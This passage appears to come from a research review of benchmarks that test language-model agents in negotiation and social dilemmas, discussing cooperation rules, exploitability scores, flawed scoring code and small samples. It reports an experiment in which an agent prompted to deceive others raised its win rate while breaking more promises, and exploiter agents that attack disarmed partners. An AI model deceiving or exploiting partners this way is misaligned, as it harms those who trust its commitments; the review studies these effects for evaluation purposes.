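The agents played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower one earns more. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players choose whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone.

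The newer models almost always defected when they played once with no extra rules. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that cooperated about half the time in three of the games but contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Cooperating lowered its payoff. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates, GPT-4o averaged −0.13 and the other five agents averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

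Tewolde and colleagues then added four kinds of rule. We can see how they work in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

A *contract* commits the players to payments that depend on their actions. If a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1 and the other player's rises from 0 to 2. Each player then earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does.

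A *mediator* is a third party that chooses a move for any player who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. A player can then delegate without risking exploitation, and each gets 2 points if both delegate.

*Repetition* lets players reward or punish the same partner later. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Two players who always cooperate can therefore expect 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points each. A player who defects from the first round, and whose partner defects in every later round, can expect 3 points from the first round and 4 from the rest, for a total of 7.

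*Reputation* also repeats the game, but with a new partner each round. Players see what their current partner did in recent rounds, and in one version they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.

The table gives the average payoff as a percentage of the distance from universal defection to universal cooperation:

| Rule | All six agents equally common | After selection |
|---|---:|---:|
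| No extra rule | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own moves only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play was much less effective when partners changed, even though players could see their partners' records. In theory, all these rules can support full cooperation among selfish players. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the agents have to coordinate on the better outcome.

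The reputation results suggest that the agents used the records poorly. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. A player who refuses to cooperate with a defector also gets a record of defecting, which a later partner may misinterpret.

"After selection" refers to a calculation in which agents with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps. No model learns or changes, so the increase from 59% to 99% under repetition comes entirely from changes in how often each agent meets the others.

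A group with a high average can also divide its gains unequally. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

The agents justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own payoff. This fits the idea that suitable rules can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents, but stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, and these agents had instructions to maximize their own points.

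CoopEval's games are dilemmas with fixed moves rather than open bargaining. Agents can propose contracts and vote on them, but they can't negotiate the terms. The results therefore show more about which rules help agents choose a known cooperative action than about whether agents can find a good deal when each has private interests.

### Human players and unreliable allies

*Cooperate to Compete* allows open negotiation, but agreements are not binding. Four players fight for territory on a map, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. They can talk in private, promise not to attack and send each other troops. O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games, including 82 in which one human played against three language-model agents. They also ran agent-only games from the same starting positions.

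The "reference agents" in the table are a mixture of six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families:

| | Humans | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

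Humans made more counteroffers than language-model agents and promised much less help. The evidence that they were also less reliable is mixed, although the paper's abstract calls the difference significant. The reliability gap of about 5 percentage points between humans and the reference agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43), and only the gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant. The difference in counteroffers between humans and the reference agents also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

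The human sample was small, with 40 students and faculty members from one university. Some played up to six games, so they had time to learn how the agents behaved. Their results may not represent professional negotiators or people in general.

O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's prompt and had it play against unmodified agents. Prompting it either to bargain more aggressively or to seek more support raised its win rate from 22.2% to 30.9%. Prompting it to deceive others when necessary raised the rate to 32.7%. With this last prompt, the share of its negotiations that involved deception rose from 21% to 83%, and the share of promises it kept fell from 71% to 62%.

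The four players could not all have benefited in this way, because only one can win each game and their win rates can't average more than 25%. The rise to 32.7% therefore reflects the unmodified agents' behavior as much as the deceptive agent's. The unmodified agents kept making deals that a less honest partner could use against them, and games played only among unmodified agents would not have fully revealed this weakness.

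### Can a cooperative group defend itself?

*Exploitability* measures how much a player can gain by taking advantage of the others. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) measured it alongside joint welfare in a modified version of the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control European powers and exchange private messages before moving their armies and fleets. Players of the original game try to conquer a majority of the map's supply centers, but in the modified game each player earns points every year equal to its number of supply centers minus its number of military units.

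A country with five centers and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centers and one unit earns four points. All seven players can therefore gain by disarming, but a disarmed country is easy to invade. The players need to agree to disarm and be able to punish anyone who attacks.

Mukobi and colleagues first measured the product of all seven players' payoffs in self-play. Among the models they tested in 2023, GPT-4 scored highest, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 outscored a player that chose moves at random. The researchers then replaced one or two players with exploiters.

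An exploiter began by playing like a GPT-4 agent. It switched to a program trained to conquer territory when the other players had ten or fewer units in total, or after three years. It switched back to playing like GPT-4, to disarm and collect points, once it held more than ten centers or only two years were left.

For a model M, the exploitability score was

E(M) = max over C of min over i in C of [uᵢ(C exploits, the rest play M) − uᵢ(everyone plays M)]

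Here C is the group of exploiters and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The formula takes the smallest gain from exploiting within each group, then the largest of these across all the groups tested. A positive score means that every member of at least one group gained by exploiting.

One exploiter could take advantage of the others. Two exploiters conquered more territory but scored lower because they had to share it. The GPT-4 agents often failed to defend themselves and continued to disarm while their neighbors prepared to attack. They also still attributed peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks had begun.

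The experiment was small, with five self-play games per model and one game for each set of exploiters. The models are also now old. An exploiter's gain is only a lower limit on exploitability, since a better exploiter might gain more. Mukobi and colleagues found that prompting a language model to exploit the others was much less effective than using the trained program, so a model that resists a prompted exploiter may still be vulnerable to a better one.

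### Reporting cooperation and exploitability together

Researchers can apply the same test to a negotiation. When all three parties in the building game are agreeable, they choose Middle for a joint gain of 80 points. By becoming firm alone, A would gain 35 more points, C would gain 5 more and B would gain none. The exploitability score for a single exploiter is the largest of these gains, 35.

The joint gain rises to 90 even though B and C together lose 25 points, so looking at it would not reveal the problem. Researchers should therefore report the other parties' losses as well as the exploiter's gain.

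Two exploiters can obstruct each other. If A is firm and either B or C is also firm, they reach no deal. If B and C are firm, they settle on South, where C gains 5 points more than at Middle and B gains the same. The score for two exploiters is therefore 0. A single exploiter can still do considerable harm, so a low score for pairs does not replace testing each party alone.

Low exploitability is not enough either, because an agent that refused every deal would be impossible to exploit but useless as a partner. A better version of B would accept Middle and South but refuse North. The group would still have a joint gain of 80 when everyone else was agreeable, but an A that insisted on North would get nothing. B's exploitability score would fall from 35 to 5, the amount C could still gain by insisting on South.

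When B refuses North, B misses out on 5 points and C on 15. In a single game, a B that cares only about its own points should accept North, and A may rely on that. If B meets the same A repeatedly, refusing once could persuade A to offer Middle from then on, which would give B 20 more points in each later game. If partners change and have no record of B's refusal, someone else may get the benefit.

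Some rules leave B no way to defend itself. Under the harbor game's automatic voting, for example, B could not refuse North. B's exploitability would then come from the rules, so replacing B with a tougher agent wouldn't reduce it.

Evaluators should therefore report exploitability alongside a cooperation score, measure both under the same rules, and describe the exploiters. Two groups of agents could both reach a joint gain of 80, but if one has an exploitability score of 35 and the other 5, the first is much less safe to send into a negotiation with strangers.

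## Whether the games measure negotiation at all

Scores for cooperation and exploitability mean little if the agents could have reached the same deals without negotiating. This is a question of *construct validity*, or how well a test measures what its designers say it measures. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks. The six-party harbor game is a good case because two groups of researchers have re-run it and checked its code.

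### A proposer that talks to nobody

García and colleagues tested whether the company's agent could succeed without the other five. It read its usual instructions, its score sheet and its opening deal, then proposed a final deal without hearing from anyone. In one version it did this in a single step. In the other it prompted itself six times, revising its plan as it went. These are the results with two models from 2024, with ten runs per setup:

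| Setup | Acceptable final deal | Deal that suits all six |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini, six agents | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone, six calls | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone, one call | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, six agents | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B alone, either version | Always | Never |

Luck alone doesn't explain the silent agents' success. Only 55 to 77 of the 720 deals are acceptable, depending on who counts, so a random deal would pass 8% to 11% of the time.

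The agents could succeed because the game's public description reveals much of what the parties want. Every agent reads that the environmental group fears for the local dolphins and sea lions, and that the other cities want compensation for lost tourism. The company's agent can therefore guess that the cities will reject a deal with no compensation, and can offer them $300 million instead of the $600 million maximum. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4 could guess most of the parties' favorite options before anyone spoke.

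Automatic voting makes the task even easier, because the company only needs a guess that meets enough thresholds and never has to persuade anyone or deal with a refusal.

The building game has the same weakness. A can meet everyone's threshold by proposing to build jointly at Middle just because that sounds like a compromise. Even a random choice would pass five times out of six. Calling the sites X, Y and Z would remove the hint in the name, and raising each disagreement payoff to 50 would make a random choice much less likely to pass.

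### What the silent baseline refutes

García and colleagues conclude that the benchmark does not measure communication and negotiation. They suspect that it mainly measures how well a model infers a compromise from the setup and follows the required format. For these two models in the ordinary compromising game, the success rate is not evidence of negotiating skill, because one agent could achieve a similar rate alone.

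The conclusion is weaker for other versions of the game. When the prompt included every reasoning step, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 70% of games with six agents but only 30% alone. In the greedy variant, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 30% of games with six agents and never alone. Some of its six-agent deals also suited everyone, but none of the proposals it made alone did. Communication may have helped in these cases, but the samples are small. With ten games each, a gap as large as 7 successes to 3 would occur about 18% of the time even if talking made no difference.

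The silent test also didn't include GPT-4, the model behind most of the original claims, or the adversarial variants, which depend on communication. It doesn't undermine the evidence that GPT-4 could act out an assigned motive, because that evidence comes from the deals the agents proposed, whether or not the company took notice of them.

Newer models may make the problem worse, because a model that can infer more from the public description has less need to talk.

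Even if the silent agent failed, the talks might be useful only for exchanging information. Researchers could test this by adding a third condition where each party states its favorite options once and the company then decides. If that works as well as 24 turns of discussion, the agents gain little from persuading each other or trading concessions.

### A rule that takes only what it needs

Another baseline replaces the language models with a simple procedure. The parties take turns editing a deal. A party that scores below its threshold goes through the issues one at a time, switching each to its own best option, and stops when it reaches the threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues had each party start with its most important issues. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues could not reproduce the original results, partly because the earlier study did not define importance clearly, so they used a random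 order instead.

Their version did well against GPT-4's reported results from the original study:

| Game | Rule, acceptable | GPT-4, acceptable | Rule, suits all six | GPT-4, suits all six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 63% | 81% | 47% | 33% |
| Game 1 | 79% | 65% | 70% | 10% |
| Game 2 | 68% | 70% | 58% | 40% |
| Game 3 | 83% | 86% | 82% | 81% |

The rule reached deals that suited all six parties more often than GPT-4 did in three games, and about equally often in Game 3. In the base game, the two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached such deals more often than either, at 55% and 65%. They also reached acceptable deals at least 90% of the time, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models by that measure.

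The comparison with the rule is not entirely fair to GPT-4, because each party following the rule edits the deal using its exact scores and never makes an arithmetic error, while a GPT-4 agent has to communicate its needs in words. But the rule succeeds because each party calculates correctly and stops demanding more once it has enough, without any persuasion or concern for others.

Stopping there can also produce poor deals. Suppose the parties in the building game start from separate buildings at North, where B scores 15. If B changes the construction issue first, they build jointly at North, with a joint gain of 90. If B changes the site first, they build separately at Middle, with a joint gain of 20, or at South, with a joint gain of 15. All three deals are acceptable to everyone, so they would count equally toward the agreement rate.

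Carrasco Pollo and colleagues point out that such a rule may miss deception, strategic withholding and other subtleties of human negotiation, which is a fair objection to using it as a model of negotiators. But if a program can reach a given success rate without these skills, the same rate is weak evidence that language-model agents have them.

### Rankings that change with the game

A benchmark should also allow researchers to compare models. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested three 2024 models in all five versions of the harbor game, with 20 runs each, and compared them with the original GPT-4 results. The table gives the percentage of acceptable final deals:

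| Game | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base | 81 | 55 | 80 | 85 |
| Base, reworded | 86 | 55 | 60 | 95 |
| Game 1 | 65 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| Game 2 | 70 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Game 3 | 86 | 55 | 0 | 80 |
| Average | 78 | 43 | 41 | 74 |

Mistral-Small looks much better than GPT-4o mini in the base game and much worse in Game 3. Their averages are almost the same, so an overall score would not show these differences. Qwen2.5-72B leads GPT-4 in the first three rows but falls 40 points behind in Game 2.

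The changes can't be ranked simply by difficulty. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave Game 3 more options worth zero points, expecting this to make agreement easier. GPT-4 did well there, but Mistral-Small failed every time. In half of those games, its company agent proposed an acceptable deal at some point, but never as its final offer. It may have struggled more with the last step, such as formatting the final proposal, than with finding a compromise.

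The results are therefore better evidence of how a model does in a particular game than of its general negotiating ability. Testing more models does not solve this problem if they all play the same game.

### Prompts that suit one model

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also tried all 16 combinations of four optional reasoning steps: scoring earlier deals, inferring others' preferences, listing candidate deals and planning ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. GPT-4o mini did best when the prompt included none of the steps and worst when it included every step except inferring others' preferences. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 90% of games with that second prompt.

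Qwen2.5-72B was ahead of the other model with all 16 prompts, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points depending on the prompt. A change of that size could easily reverse the order of two models that are closer in ability.

The original comparison may have favored GPT-4, because Abdelnabi and colleagues tried six prompt structures with GPT-4 and then used the best one to test the Llama, Mixtral and Gemini models. Picking the highest of six results also tends to overstate GPT-4's success rate, because the winning prompt may have scored highest partly by chance.

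### Errors in the scoring code

Both replications found errors in the original code that affect what counts as success. According to Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, the evaluation script lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every game, instead of adding the 10-point bonus only when all six parties accepted. A deal worth 49 points to the company could therefore pass even if the union also fell short of its own threshold. In that case the company would earn no bonus and should reject the deal.

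The script also handled unreadable final proposals too generously. If it couldn't read the company's last deal, it used the most recent one it could read, so an agent that failed at the final step could receive credit for an earlier proposal.

Formatting errors also distorted the measure of leaked secrets. Agents had to put their public message between special markers. If an agent left the markers out, the program showed the agent's private reasoning to everyone, and the evaluation could count this as the agent revealing its scores. The leak rate for the small model Llama-3-8B fell from 69% to zero after Carrasco Pollo and colleagues changed how the program handled such errors.

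That fix also changed the success rates, which fell for four of the six re-tested models and rose for the other two. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 65% to 44%, for example, while Phi-3.5-mini's rose from 10% to 35%. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that agents had reached more deals when they could read one another's private reasoning, which would explain only the falls. The researchers also excluded games without a readable public message, including 40% of Llama-2-13B's, so the remaining games may not be representative.

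García and colleagues found another problem with how the program detected deals. It looked for option codes in the public message, so it could miss a deal that an agent described in ordinary words. A model could therefore lose points for writing more like a human negotiator.

The replications still differ on the number of acceptable deals in the base game. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55, as the original study did, while García and colleagues count 77. The lowered threshold could explain some of the difference, since it would make more deals acceptable, but neither replication reconciles the two counts. At least 22 deals are acceptable by only one of the counts. If each replication scored its games by its own count, the same final deal could be a success in one and a failure in the other.

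Carrasco Pollo and colleagues do not think the errors invalidate the original results. That view is reasonable for the formatting errors, because GPT-4 followed the format and leaked no scores. It is less certain for the lowered threshold, which could affect any model. Both replications used other models, so neither shows how GPT-4's original games would score under the corrected rules.

### How much ten or twenty games can show

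Even with perfect code, a small number of games leaves a lot of uncertainty. GPT-4o mini's 80% success rate with six agents comes from 8 successes in 10 games. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the *Wilson interval*:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of games, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the result is compatible both with a model that succeeds about half the time and with one that almost always succeeds.

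A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 55% to 105%, which includes impossible values. It uses an approximation based on the central limit theorem, which works best with large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals and the similar Jeffreys intervals performed best in simulations with yes-or-no outcomes.

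The comparison with the silent baseline is also uncertain. Both observed rates were 80%, but each came from ten games, so the true rates could differ by about 34 percentage points in either direction. The experiment shows that one agent can often succeed alone, but it is too small to rule out an effect of talking.

The same caution applies to GPT-4o mini's surprising rise from 11 to 16 successes in 20 games when the environmental group was greedy. The intervals, 34% to 74% and 58% to 92%, overlap considerably. If greed had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's rise from 17 to 19 successes is even weaker evidence.

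When the mayor and the union were greedy, successes rose from 11 to 19, a larger increase that is harder to attribute to chance. In a single comparison, an increase this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But this was the largest difference among six comparisons for that model, and an extreme result is more likely to appear in six comparisons than in one.

These calculations assume that the games are independent. Both the original study and García and colleagues set the models' *temperature* to 0, which removes most or all of the randomness from their answers, so their games differed mainly in the order in which agents spoke. With no other agents to change the order, Qwen2.5-32B gave the same silent answer every time, so ten runs provide no more evidence than one.

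### The language of the talks

Nearly all of these experiments are in English. Besides their resource-exchange game, Sinha and colleagues had the same older models play an ultimatum game and a buying and selling game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. They planned 360 games for each combination of game and language.

In the ultimatum game, the acceptance rate was 93.1% in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The differences from English were statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 38 out of 100 in Punjabi and 43 in English. But in the buying and selling game, agreement rates were at least 97% in every language, and how the two sides divided the surplus did not differ significantly by language.

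Language therefore affected some parts of bargaining, but the evidence doesn't support a general claim that agents are less cooperative in Indian languages. The comparison with English is also flawed, because only agents in the other conditions were told to speak and bargain only in the given language and to "negotiate accordingly". That instruction could have changed their behavior by itself. Rewording it or writing it in the target language produced similar patterns, but a fairer comparison would also tell the English agents to bargain in English.

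A six-party game could be more sensitive to the language it is played in, because agents have to explain their interests to five others, or less sensitive, because the proposer can ignore what the others say. Testing this would require many more runs, because an effect of 6 to 9 percentage points, like those in the ultimatum game, would be very hard to detect with 20 games per language.

### From score sheets to real bargaining

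A valid game should also help predict how agents behave when they bargain for real people. The main obstacle is that the prompt in a scoreable game tells the agent exactly what each option is worth to it, while an agent bargaining for a person has to work out what that person wants. One question in Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, was whether agents could do this and make deals people would be happy with.

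The lack of score sheets also makes real results harder to judge. The 186 deals came from more than 500 listed items, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Some items may have gone unsold because no price suited both sides, not because the agents negotiated badly. Participants' satisfaction can't reliably replace scores either, because those with the weaker model got worse deals without seeming to notice.

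People may also choose not to delegate the whole negotiation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI delegates with advisors and coaches in multi-party negotiation. A person who makes the final decision can correct an agent's mistakes or overrule a good proposal, and the harbor game doesn't measure either effect. Its agents also bargain without a user present. This could matter because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how agents behave in negotiation.

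*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* treats agreement with real-world outcomes as part of validity. It recommends combining several kinds of evidence and increasing exposure to possible harm in stages. For negotiation, researchers could start with scoreable games and then have agents negotiate small purchases for volunteers. If the volunteers privately wrote down their worst acceptable price before each negotiation, researchers could calculate their gains afterwards and check whether the agents that did well in the game also did well for the volunteers.

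### A checklist for negotiation games

Researchers who build or choose a negotiation game can check five things before treating its scores as evidence of negotiation:

- *A silent baseline that fails.* Let the proposer decide alone, using every prompt in the study. If it does about as well as the full group, either remove the hints from the role descriptions or draw new score sheets at random for each game.
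- *Real voting.* Let each agent accept or refuse the final deal, and record whether the deal met its threshold. This separates a party that holds out for more from one that accepts a bad deal by mistake.
- *Room to improve among acceptable deals.* Score how much the parties gain as well as whether they agree. Include acceptable deals that the parties could improve without hurting anyone, as in Game 3, so that stopping at the first acceptable deal has a visible cost.
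- *Several games.* Vary the subject and the structure of the payoffs, and report each game separately. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues used the original prompt to generate ten new games, all ten were about construction projects. Removing words such as "project" and "resources" produced more varied subjects, including a military budget and a conference.
- *Enough runs.* Detecting a difference between true success rates of 55% and 80% takes about 54 games per condition for an 80% chance of success. For 70% and 80%, it takes about 290. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), with its 1,800 games per agent, also balances who plays buyer or seller and who opens.
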